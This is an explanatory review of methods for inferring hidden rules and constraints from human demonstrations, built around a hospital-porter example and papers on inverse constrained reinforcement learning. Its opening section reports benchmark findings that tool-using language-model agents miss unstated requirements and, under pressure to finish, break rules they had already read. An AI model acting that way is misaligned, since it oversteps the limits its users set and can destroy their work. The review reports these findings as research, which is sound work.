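# Inferring Human Constraints and Norms from Examples as Readable Rules

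## What it means to learn a rule from examples

Learning rules from examples means working out which rules people follow, from what they do or how they judge what others do, and expressing those rules in a form a person can read and edit. The form may be a list of forbidden places, a formula, a short program or a sentence of plain English. This matters because people follow many rules they never state, and a machine given only the stated goal will break them.

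*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) gives examples from six hours of video of two cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. The robots mostly avoided collisions, but one drove at the gap between the first and second person in a café queue and stopped there before going round. Outside a toilet, a robot steered between two travellers and their bags and stopped in front of the door. Travellers know not to do these things without a sign telling them. Brown and colleagues picked clips that show such trouble clearly, so the clips can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

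Language models that act through software tools have the same difficulty. A user who asks one to "delete old documents to free up space" does not want to lose the files of a live project or files with no backup, but mentions neither. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 scenarios around such unstated requirements, and the best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of them. Models probably fail less often in everyday use, because they kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it, and stronger models have since come out.

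Agents sometimes break rules they have already seen. Inferring rules from examples doesn't help in those cases, because it addresses ignorance of a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that were impossible to finish without breaking a rule. The same rule appeared either in the user's instruction or in an internal document. The models broke it in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2% when it was only in the document. In a version with added pressure to finish, agents that broke the rule had nearly always seen its text before using a work tool.

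The simplest way to tell a machine the rules is to write them down, but often people can't. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging on a motorway, where the right gap to leave depends on speed, traffic and weather, and drivers judge it from experience. Even when someone can put a rule into words, its meaning may change when it is translated into a form a machine can check. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, report a benchmark on which language models translated plain language into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the meaning. This is a single benchmark, and they rate the certainty of most of their evidence as very low. Behaviour, however, can often be recorded.

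### The porter's three routes

A hospital porter can carry samples to the laboratory along a ward corridor, through the lobby, or outdoors. Scored by speed, the corridor gets −4, the lobby −6 and the outdoor route −7. On ten runs the light over the corridor is red and the porter takes the lobby. On two later runs the light is green and the porter takes the corridor. The hospital then buys a delivery robot, which has the three scores and the record of the twelve runs but isn't told what the light means.

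Using the scores alone, the robot would take the corridor every time, whether or not the red light is on. It must learn the rule from the record. The case is invented, but Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) did the fieldwork for *Robots in organizations* in a hospital that already used an autonomous delivery robot.

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the porter, a state is a position and the colour of the light, and an action is a choice of direction. The transitions are certain because the porter always arrives in the lobby after turning towards it, and the light stays the same colour for the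 whole run.

A trajectory is any possible sequence of states and actions, whether or not anyone has taken it. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory by someone assumed to respect the rules, so the porter has supplied twelve demonstrations. The total reward of a trajectory ξ, written R(ξ), is the sum of the rewards along it.

The scores −4, −6 and −7 are the nominal reward, the known part of the goal before any hidden rule is added. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to get a nominal reward. A designer can write down something generic, such as "minimise time to the goal", or learn it from earlier behaviour, when the hidden restriction was absent. They take the second approach with people walking across an empty space, then use the learned reward as the baseline for detecting a new obstacle.

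The robot lacks a constraint, which is a set of states, actions or trajectories that is off limits whatever reward it would bring. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general-purpose model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road the law forbids speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine cannot accelerate the car at more than 4 m/s². Recordings of that car will contain neither the illegal speeds nor the impossible accelerations, and both limits count as constraints. A constraint can therefore be a physical limit as well as a norm, in the sense of a community's rule about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

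### From behaviour to reward

Most of this work descends from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions in every state, that earns as much of it as possible, whereas IRL infers the reward from behaviour. The problem goes back to Kalman's work on control theory in 1964, and Ng and Russell brought it to MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted the reward rather than the policy because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

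Ng and Russell pointed out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. An IRL method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates.

Most constraint-learning methods inherit a principle from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces. Their reward was a weighted sum of road features, such as miles of motorway, miles of local road, and numbers of left and right turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the drivers' trips, but some favour one route over another for no reason found in the features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the greatest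 entropy because it adds no preference beyond what the data require.

The form of that distribution follows in a few lines. Suppose the reward is already known and the only requirement is that the average reward match the observed average. Maximise the entropy −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ) subject to that requirement and to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero makes log P(ξ) equal to a constant plus a multiple of R(ξ). Call the multiple β, and

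$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta R(\xi)}$$

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all feasible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum-entropy assumption: the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. The number β says how closely the person keeps to the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person approaches a perfect optimiser. Many papers fold β into the reward and leave it out of the formula, which amounts to β = 1.

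For the porter, with no hidden rule, the formula gives:

| Route | Reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward corridor | −4 | 33.3% | 84.4% | 99.74% |
| Lobby | −6 | 33.3% | 11.4% | 0.25% |
| Outdoors | −7 | 33.3% | 4.2% | 0.01% |

At β = 1, a single trip through the lobby is unremarkable, but ten in a row have a probability of about four in ten billion. Something other than the nominal reward must be influencing the choice of route. The maximum-entropy assumption lets a learner measure how badly the nominal reward explains the trips. Scobee and Sastry use this measure to infer constraints by looking for the prohibition that would make the observed trips most probable.

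The formula applies to whole trajectories, which affects the probabilities it gives. Ziebart and colleagues contrast it with a model in which the person makes a separate choice at every junction. If three routes from A to B are equally good and two of them share their first stretch, the junction-by-junction model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, purely because of where the roads fork. These probabilities can change for the trip back. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

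The formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues offer an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The formula is also a crude model of people, because it treats every departure from the best route as noise that depends only on the reward lost. It gives the same probability to a porter who goes through the lobby to greet a friend as to one who goes that way to obey a light.

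Plain IRL could account for the twelve runs by lowering the reward for entering the corridor on red. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead keeps the nominal reward fixed and looks for a constraint. Both explanations can fit the record perfectly but predict different behaviour when conditions change. Liu and colleagues show this with two paths, one earning 10 and the other 9, and an expert who always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the first path would explain the choice, since it reduces that path's reward to 8.5, but so would a ban on the path. If the second path then becomes slower and earns only 8, a planner using the penalty switches to the first path, while one using the ban stays off it. Liu and colleagues also recognise soft constraints, which cap the expected cost of violations and so tolerate occasional ones, but "constraint" alone here means a ban.

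### Demonstrations, labels and comparisons

The porter's record consists of demonstrations, so it contains no violations, such as someone walking down the corridor under a red light and being told off. The learner has to supply these missing negative cases, and it can do so only by using the nominal reward. Scobee and Sastry explain the reasoning in earlier work by Chou and colleagues: if the demonstrator could have earned more by going another way and did not, something must have prevented it. This inference depends on the reward being right and the demonstrator being competent. For example, if the lobby were actually the quicker route, ten trips through it would not be evidence about the light.

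Traces labelled safe or unsafe fill the gap directly. Someone marks each whole trace as acceptable or not, and the learner looks for conditions that every safe trace meets and every unsafe trace breaks at some point. The learner doesn't need a reward. If the ward manager marks one trip through the corridor on red as unsafe, the robot gets direct evidence of something it could only guess at from ten detours. However, a label on a whole trace doesn't identify which step was at fault. Someone also has to produce the unsafe trace, in reality or in simulation, and that may be the harder part when a car or a patient is involved.

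In a preference comparison, a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. The standard model of such answers, named after Bradley and Terry, has the same exponential shape as the maximum-entropy assumption but only two options in the denominator:

$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred to } \xi_2) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_1)}}{e^{R(\xi_1)} + e^{R(\xi_2)}}$$

A judge using only the porter's nominal reward should choose the corridor over the lobby about 88% of the time, so a supervisor who picks the lobby whenever the light is red must care about something besides speed. Comparisons like this are easy to collect and need no expert performance, which suits cases where people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. But a comparison shows only which route the supervisor prefers, not whether the other one is forbidden. When the light is red, the supervisor would choose the lobby over the corridor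 because the corridor is forbidden, and would also choose it over the outdoor route, which is allowed, because the lobby is quicker.

### Readable rules and neural reward models

A program can learn two different kinds of object from any of this evidence. The first is a symbolic rule, an expression built from predicates. Predicates are named yes-or-no tests on a situation, such as "the light is red" or "the porter is in the corridor", and they can be combined into a rule such as "never be in the corridor while the light is red". The program searches through the expressions its language allows and keeps one that fits the examples, usually preferring short ones. It can only find rules that its vocabulary can express. If nobody has supplied a predicate for the colour of the light, the porter's twelve runs look inconsistent, because the porter avoided the corridor ten times and used it twice.

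A neural reward model is a neural network that takes in a state or a trajectory and outputs a score. A program trains it by adjusting the network's weights in small steps until the scores make the observed choices likely. Ziebart and colleagues scored taxi routes with a weighted sum of 22 hand-picked features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a network to get past the limits of linear models. The network can form its own combinations of its inputs, so a designer doesn't have to guess in advance that the light matters, as long as the input includes it. However, the criteria are then in the network's weights, where nobody can read them.

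This division does not match the one between constraints and rewards. Liu and colleagues describe ICRL methods that learn a constraint as a neural network, which gives the probability that each action is allowed in each state. They count this output as an aid to interpretation because the probability has a plain meaning. It does, but it doesn't show the reasons for the verdict. If a network gives "corridor, red light" a 2% chance of being allowed, a person can't tell from that number whether the light, the hour or the ward made the difference, and has to test cases one by one to find out.

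## Finding the forbidden states that best explain behaviour

Scobee and Sastry found an efficient way to search for the prohibition that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Many later ICRL methods start from their formula, but several no longer produce a readable list of prohibitions.

### States, actions and features

Scobee and Sastry write each constraint as a set of forbidden state-action pairs. A state constraint contains every pair with one particular state, so the person must never be in that state. An action constraint contains every pair with one particular action, whatever the state. A feature constraint contains every pair that has a particular feature, and can cover many states. For the porter, "corridor, red light" is a single state, while "corridor" is a feature that covers two states, one for each light colour.

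They then add a yes-or-no feature for each state and each action. Every candidate ban now has the same form, "this feature must never be present", so a program can compare a ban on a state directly with a ban on an action.

To impose a ban, the program deletes the banned actions from the model. This can leave a state with no permitted action. Someone following the rules would avoid such a state if they could foresee it, so the program also bans the moves that lead there, and repeats the check until nothing changes. The result is a short list of bans, such as "never enter cell 14" and "never move diagonally upwards". Anyone who knows what the entries refer to can read the list, remove one and run the planner again.

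### Why the best ban removes the most probability

Suppose that every constraint is equally plausible before any evidence comes in. By Bayes' rule, the most probable constraint is then the one under which the demonstrations are most likely. For a set D of N independent demonstrations and a constraint C, the maximum-entropy assumption gives

$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{\xi \in D} \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

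as long as every demonstration obeys C. If even one breaks it, the likelihood is zero. Z(C) is the sum of the exponentials over the trajectories that C still allows.

The rewards are known, so the numerators are the same whatever C is, and only Z(C) can change. A ban takes terms out of that sum. Divided by the original Z, those terms are exactly the probabilities that the unconstrained model gave to the trajectories now ruled out. If they add up to p, then Z(C) is (1 − p) times Z, and

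$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{P(D)}{(1-p)^N}$$

The best constraint is therefore the one with the largest p that rules out no demonstration. If a ban removes half the probability, each demonstration becomes twice as likely, and ten demonstrations together become 1,024 times as likely. A ban on a place people would hardly ever have gone barely raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, even if the ban is real.

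Because behaviour that breaks a rule gets zero probability, one careless demonstration can eliminate the true constraint, and the program then has to use a weaker one. Scobee and Sastry list this among the drawbacks of their method.

### The porter's corridor

Take the ten red-light runs first, with the unconstrained route probabilities for β = 1 (corridor 0.844, lobby 0.114, outdoors 0.042).

| Forbidden | Chance of the lobby on one run | Likelihood of ten lobby runs |
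|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.4% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Outdoor route | 11.9% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Corridor | 73.1% | 0.044 |
| Corridor and outdoor route | 100% | 1 |

Banning the corridor makes the record about a hundred million times more likely. Banning the outdoor route as well raises the likelihood to 1, because the lobby is then the only way left. Choosing by likelihood alone would therefore mean banning both, even though the outdoor route is just slower and nothing in the story suggests that the porter is forbidden to use it.

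In every task, adding a ban that no demonstration violates can only shrink Z(C), so it never lowers the likelihood. A program free to choose any set of state-action pairs will therefore always forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. The robot would then copy the porter's movements without learning which of them mattered.

The porter used the corridor on the two green-light runs. If the three places are the only features, adding these runs rules out a corridor ban. The program can then ban only the outdoor route, and banning it doesn't explain the detours. If "corridor while red" is also a candidate, the program can ban that combination and leave the corridor open on green. The twelve runs then have a likelihood of about 0.03, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with no ban.

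### Adding one ban at a time

Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to stop the program from banning everything. Two of these are having a designer supply a library of plausible constraints and penalising constraints by size. The penalty is sensible but takes a lot of computation to apply. A grid of 81 cells with eight moves has 648 state-action pairs, so there are 2⁶⁴⁸ possible sets of pairs to ban, and even the combinations of single-feature bans are far too many to check.

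They chose a greedy algorithm. It first calculates what share of trajectories would touch each state, action and feature at least once. To do this, it moves all the trajectories forward from the start, one step at a time, and counts only each trajectory's first contact with an item. Among the items that appear in no demonstration, it then bans the one with the largest share. It recalculates the shares with that ban in place and picks again.

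Greedily choosing the single best item each time can miss a better combination. But the problem has the same form as maximum coverage, where a fixed number of sets must be chosen to cover as many elements as possible, so the same guarantee applies. After two rounds, the greedy list removes at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. Longer lists always remove at least 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

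Scobee and Sastry stop the search when the best remaining ban would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a set threshold. The KL divergence measures how far the frequencies the model predicts are from the observed ones. They use it instead of the likelihood because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations, which makes it awkward as a stopping criterion.

By the formula above, a ban that removes a share p of the remaining probability reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 for this reduction in both their tests, which amounts to banning a place if no demonstration went there and the model predicted that more than 9.5% of trips would.

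That rule doesn't account for the number of demonstrations, which is a weakness. Suppose we expect 10% of trips to pass through a permitted cell. There is a 35% chance that none of ten demonstrations passes through it, and when that happens the algorithm can wrongly ban it. With a hundred demonstrations, the chance is below one in 30,000.

In a related case, the algorithm wrongly bans the porter's outdoor route. After the corridor ban, the model predicts that 26.9% of red-light trips will go outdoors. None did, so at a threshold of 0.1 the algorithm bans the outdoor route too. At β = 3 the predicted share is only 4.7%, and the algorithm stops after banning the corridor. The false ban comes from underestimating how consistent the porter is, which leads the algorithm to mistake reliable behaviour for a second prohibition.

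### The two tests

The simulated test used a 9-by-9 grid in which some cells, moves and coloured features were forbidden. Agents walked from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, preferring short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified a feature, a move and then cells, all of which were in fact forbidden. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

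Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten draws for each setting. False bans decreased with more demonstrations and increased with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the observed frequencies closely even though many of its bans were false, so a close match is poor evidence that the rules are right.

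The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, which was divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm could ban only squares. It detected that something was blocking the middle of the room, but didn't ban all of the obstacle's squares, because the bans it had already chosen made people unlikely to reach the rest. It also banned three squares of open floor. Lowering the threshold would have banned more of the obstacle's squares, at the risk of more false bans.

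Each ban is a cross on a map, so someone who can see the room could quickly correct those three mistakes. But the list doesn't include reasons for the bans, so a square inside the obstacle gets the same cross as a square that people happened to miss.

### Better routes not taken

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had already addressed the problem without a probability model of behaviour. If the demonstrator could have taken a route to the same goal that met their objective better than the one they chose, the method treats that route as unsafe. Each safe demonstration therefore yields a set of unsafe trajectories that nobody had to perform.

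Their method divides the space into cells and gives each an unknown value, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The values along a demonstration must add up to 0, and the values along a trajectory that scores better on the task's objective than the demonstration must add up to at least 1. These conditions form an integer program, and a solver looks for an assignment of 0s and 1s that meets them all.

Finding trajectories that score better than the demonstrations is the hard part, and the method samples them at random. A long unsafe trajectory is also weak evidence, because any of its cells could be the unsafe one. So the method changes only one point in a demonstration. If the altered trajectory scores better, the new point must be unsafe.

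Several maps may still fit the evidence. To find out which cells are certain, the method assumes that a cell is safe and uses the solver to look for a map that agrees with the evidence. If there is none, the cell must be unsafe. In a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, there are 2²⁵ possible maps, about 34 million. Four demonstrations alone cut these to 256. By including the lower-cost trajectories, Chou and colleagues got down to three. No further task of that kind could separate those three, which is one of the limits on what obedient behaviour can reveal.

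This approach does better than maximum likelihood on the porter's red-light runs. The corridor is a better route than the lobby, yet the porter avoided it, so it must be forbidden. The outdoor route is worse than the lobby, so the porter would avoid it even if it were allowed, and it stays undecided. When the green-light runs are added and the cells don't record the light's colour, the corridor would have to be both safe and unsafe, so the solver reports that no map fits. This is a useful warning that the vocabulary is missing something. At a threshold of 0.1, the greedy algorithm would return only an empty list.

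Chou and colleagues can also allow for demonstrators whose routes are worse than the best one by a known margin, but the evidence weakens quickly. If the porter's trips might cost up to 50% more than necessary, a lobby trip costing 6 shows only that routes costing less than 4 are forbidden. The corridor costs exactly 4, so the trip doesn't show whether it is forbidden. For people steering a simulated car, they used a graded version that treats routes costing over 10% less than the human's as certainly unsafe, and lowers the probability of being unsafe steadily to zero as the costs become equal.

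Scobee and Sastry object that the method has no principled way to rank the remaining maps. A designer who wants a ranking has to choose a preference, such as one for smooth regions. Their likelihood provides a ranking, but the porter example shows that this ranking can be wrong.

Both methods produce a map of cells, which gets unwieldy as the number of dimensions grows. Chou, Ozay and Berenson later described the unsafe region by a set of parameters and solved for those instead, in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2020). The result can remain readable if the parameters mean something to a person, such as the edges of a box.

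### A neural network in place of the list

The greedy algorithm has to list the states and know where each action leads. A walking robot's states can't be listed because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) keeps the likelihood formula and replaces the list with a neural network.

The network takes a state and an action and outputs a number ζ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The score of a trajectory, ζ(ξ), is the product of the numbers along it, so one forbidden step is enough to bring the whole trajectory close to zero. This score takes the place of the yes-or-no check on whether a trajectory obeys C. To make the demonstrations more likely, the program adjusts the weights θ in the direction

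$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\xi \in D} \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi) \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi)\big]$$

where π_θ is the policy that earns the most nominal reward under the current constraint, with some randomness. The first term raises ζ wherever the demonstrator went. The second lowers it wherever the current policy goes. Where the two agree, the terms cancel.

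Training alternates between the policy and the network. With no constraint yet, a robot trained on the porter's scores heads for the corridor. The porter didn't go there on red, so training lowers ζ for that state. The program then retrains the policy, which now mostly picks the lobby, and the corrections to ζ shrink towards zero. On a larger map, the policy would try the next shortcut and training would lower ζ there too. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere to keep the number of bans small, as the stopping threshold did for the list.

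Retraining a policy is slow, so the program updates the network several times on the same trajectories. It reweights the trajectories to account for the change in ζ, and stops updating when the old policy no longer approximates the new one well enough. In an ablation on one of the robots, Anwar and colleagues found that both the reweighting and the early stopping mattered.

They tested the method on two simulated robots and a track where an agent should drive laps but can earn more by stepping back and forth over one reward tile. The robots were rewarded for distance and could move backwards more easily than forwards, so the hidden rule forbade positions with x below −3. In all three tests, agents trained with the learned constraints performed as well as the demonstrator. So did agents trained with a competing method based on imitation learning, and the two methods differed only when the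 learned constraints were applied to new robots.

A single inequality, x < −3, describes the robots' rule completely. The trained network has much the same effect, but to find the inequality in it, someone would have to suspect that x mattered and plot the output against it. One of the robots has 113 numbers in its state, so without that suspicion it isn't obvious which to plot. A person also can't remove a single ban from the network, because changing a weight may affect many states at once.

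The network's output never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so Anwar and colleagues allow the policy a very small expected cost instead of forbidding violations outright.

### Constraints that hold on average

That small allowance is a limited form of soft constraint. In general, a soft constraint gives each step a cost c and requires the expected total over a run to stay at or below a threshold. The constraint is hard when the threshold is the lowest possible total, usually zero, because then no run may exceed it. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard version of this limit applies to every run, while a soft version allows a run that uses 5 units if another uses 1.

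They wanted this for two reasons. Where outcomes are partly random, people can rarely reduce the chance of a violation to zero, and demonstrations also contain lapses and sensor errors. Suppose that on an eleventh red-light run, the porter uses the corridor because a patient is bleeding. Under the maximum-likelihood method, that one run eliminates the ban. A soft constraint that allowed the corridor on one red-light run in eleven would fit the record, but it would include only how often the exception occurs, not the reason for it. A robot that followed it could use its one exception when there is no emergency.

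Gaurav and colleagues' method also alternates between two steps. First it finds the policy that earns the most reward within the current constraint. Then it adjusts the constraint to raise the cost of the policies found so far as much as possible while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the threshold. They prove that an idealised version ends with the demonstrator's behaviour if only one policy achieves the demonstrator's reward. The practical version uses a weighted mixture of past policies and does not have that guarantee.

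They compared their method with an older one by Anwar and colleagues in four small environments, measuring the squared error between the true and learned constraints. The error ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 for the newer method and from 0.11 to 0.27 for the older one. They suspect that the older method needed more careful tuning for each environment, so the comparison may overstate the newer method's advantage.

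The learned cost is again a neural network, but on recordings of motorway driving it had only two inputs, the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle in front. A person can therefore view the whole constraint as a shaded picture and check whether it marks ordinary human driving as costly. The competing methods put a high cost on more of the states the drivers had actually been in than this one did. Individual values are harder to interpret, because doubling both the cost and the threshold leaves the constraint unchanged. A cost of 0.4, for example, can't be interpreted without knowing the threshold. The constraint also applies to an average, so no single run can show that a robot has broken it.

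*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) keeps a more readable form, with a separate penalty for each named action, state and feature. As Gaurav and colleagues point out, however, the method subtracts these penalties from the reward, so they are not constraints.

### Attaching a degree of confidence

All of these methods return a single answer, even when another fits the evidence almost as well. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead presents a method that infers a probability distribution over constraints. The method also accepts partial trajectories and imperfect demonstrations, and the distribution can help choose what to ask the demonstrator next.

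The porter's red-light runs show what this adds. Suppose the learner starts by giving each route an independent 50% chance of being forbidden. After it sees the record, the corridor is almost certainly forbidden, and the probability for the outdoor route is 96%. If the starting probability is 10%, the outdoor figure falls to 72%, and if it is 1%, to 19%. The corridor stays above 99.99% in all three cases. The evidence is therefore enough to settle whether the corridor is forbidden, but the conclusion about the outdoor route depends heavily on the starting probability. A plain list of bans would hide that difference. Putting a probability beside each entry shows a reviewer which ones to question, and the list remains at least as readable.

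*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) uses groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked, so it can infer that some violations are worse than others. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson describe a planner that weighs performance against all the constraints that might hold and updates its beliefs about them as the robot moves. A distribution can also represent uncertainty about a neural constraint, as in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but nobody can read that constraint as a rule.

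*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose the level of confidence. It defines the feasibility of a trajectory as the fraction of people who would judge it safe, and represents uncertainty about that fraction with a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown proportions. A user who asks for 90% confidence gets the value that the true fraction exceeds with 90% probability. That value is 0.46 if the equivalent of two past observations count in favour of the trajectory and none against, and 0.98 if 98 count in favour and none against. A neural network produces these counts by comparing the trajectory with each demonstration.

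The method looks for a constraint that is, with the chosen confidence, at least as strict as the true one. A constraint that banned everything would qualify, so Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also have the user state how much reward the robot must earn. If the best policy under the inferred constraint earns less than that, there are too few demonstrations and the user should collect more. People still can't read the inferred rule.

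### People with different aims

The methods so far assume that the demonstrators share one known reward. But drivers who obey the same speed limit may have different goals, with some wanting the fastest road and others the prettiest. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to recover the shared bans and the separate preferences together, without knowing who produced which trajectory.

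Their program starts with a guess at each type's preferences and calculates the probability that each trajectory came from each type. It then refits the preferences and adds bans, using the same kind of greedy search and KL threshold as Scobee and Sastry. The search scores each unvisited state by how much banning it would raise the likelihood of the whole collection of trajectories. Then it repeats. In a 6-by-6 grid with ten trips by a walker who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks, the program banned the water tiles that neither could enter and learned which terrain each walker preferred. Both results are easy to read because the bans form a map and the preferences are a weight for each type of terrain.

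On a 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues report a squared error of 0.027 for their program, against 0.25 for a later version of the maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural one. Most of this advantage seems to come from something other than separating the two types of walker, perhaps from estimating the reward instead of taking it as given. In another of their experiments, which used 50 random sets of demonstrations from both types, the program had an error of 0.023 when fitted with two types and 0.027 with only one, a difference much smaller than the variation between sets.

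The program also banned some ordinary tiles that neither walker had visited. In the 50-set experiment, about 13% of its bans were false. Raising the threshold reduces such errors, and the highest value tested, 2, gave the fewest. But by the formula above, a threshold of 2 allows a ban only where the model predicted more than 86% of trips would go, so the program would not ban the porter's corridor on red, where the figure is 84.4%.

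## What obedient behaviour cannot reveal

More demonstrations usually mean fewer false bans, but some mistakes remain however many demonstrations there are. A rule is identifiable if the available kind of evidence, in unlimited quantity, could single it out. Rules often aren't identifiable from people who always obey, because different rules can produce exactly the same behaviour. People stay out of places they may not enter, but also out of places they have no reason to visit. They may avoid a route because it is banned or because it carries a heavy penalty. A careful driver avoids hitting a tree, but also avoids every position from which hitting it is inevitable.

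### A ban, or nowhere worth going

Demonstrations of obedient behaviour show only what is allowed. If a demonstrator enters a place that a proposed rule bans, that rule is wrong, but no demonstration can show that the proposed rules omit a real ban. The demonstrations alone therefore fit a rule set that bans nothing, one that bans everything the demonstrators didn't do, and many in between.

The nominal reward helps only where a skipped route would have scored higher. The porter's outdoor route is slower than the lobby, so a perfectly consistent porter would never take it even if it were allowed, and a thousand more red-light runs to the laboratory would give no evidence about whether it is banned. A less consistent porter would sometimes go outdoors if the rules allowed it, so a long record with no such trips would be evidence of a ban, provided the learner knows how inconsistent the porter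 is.

We can infer even less from demonstrations when the reward is unknown. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, treat rules as limits on expected costs. If two demonstrators each keep within a limit, so does someone who tosses a coin to decide which of them to copy. Every mixture of demonstrated behaviour is therefore safe. They prove that no other policy is certain to be safe, because for any such policy, some combination of goals and limits would make it unsafe and all the demonstrators' behaviour optimal.

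A robot that sticks to the mixtures will be safe, but it may perform badly on a task unlike those demonstrated. Lindner and colleagues show that this loss in performance approaches zero as the number of demonstrations grows, provided the demonstrators are close to optimal and their goals come from the same distribution as the robot's.

When the reward is known, the usual remedy is to prefer small rule sets. This preference is an assumption about rules, and the demonstrations don't support it. It works when the real rules are few and each one visibly changes what people do. It misses a ban on a place where nobody would have gone anyway, and that omission does no harm until a new task gives the robot a reason to go there.

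### Several tasks, one constraint

A second errand can supply the missing evidence. Suppose the porter also delivers to the laundry, and the outdoor route is the quickest way there. A single trip outdoors shows that the route is open, and the robot can use that information on laboratory runs too.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, build a method on this idea. They assume that the tasks have different known rewards but share the same environment and the same constraint. The program finds the best policy for each task under its current guess at the constraint. It then looks for a cost function c that makes these policies as expensive as possible compared with the demonstrators':

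$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^{E}, c)\Big]$$

Here K is the number of tasks, π_k is the program's policy for task k, π_k^E is the demonstrator's policy, and J is the expected total cost. The program considers only cost functions under which no demonstrator exceeds the limit, then repeats both steps. If a place gives high reward in one task but a demonstrator visits it in another, it is now harder to ban, because banning it would raise that demonstrator's cost.

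Researchers tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalised for it, and each of ten tasks had a different goal in the right-hand column. On a 10-by-10 map, a network trained on a single task found all the real walls but also marked 15 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten cells in the goal column. Training ten networks separately and averaging their maps did no better, probably because each network marked cells as walls when only the other tasks required entering them. One network trained on all ten tasks together mapped every cell correctly.

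Exact recovery is much harder in general. Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees it, but the condition requires as many optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, which is 648 for a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves. No demonstrator may behave like a mixture of the others, and the constraint must keep each one from doing better. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems. They prove instead that if the constraint is learned from enough tasks, a robot using it will on average be nearly as safe as the demonstrators on new tasks from the same distribution. This average guarantee doesn't help with an unusual task, where a missed rule is most likely to matter.

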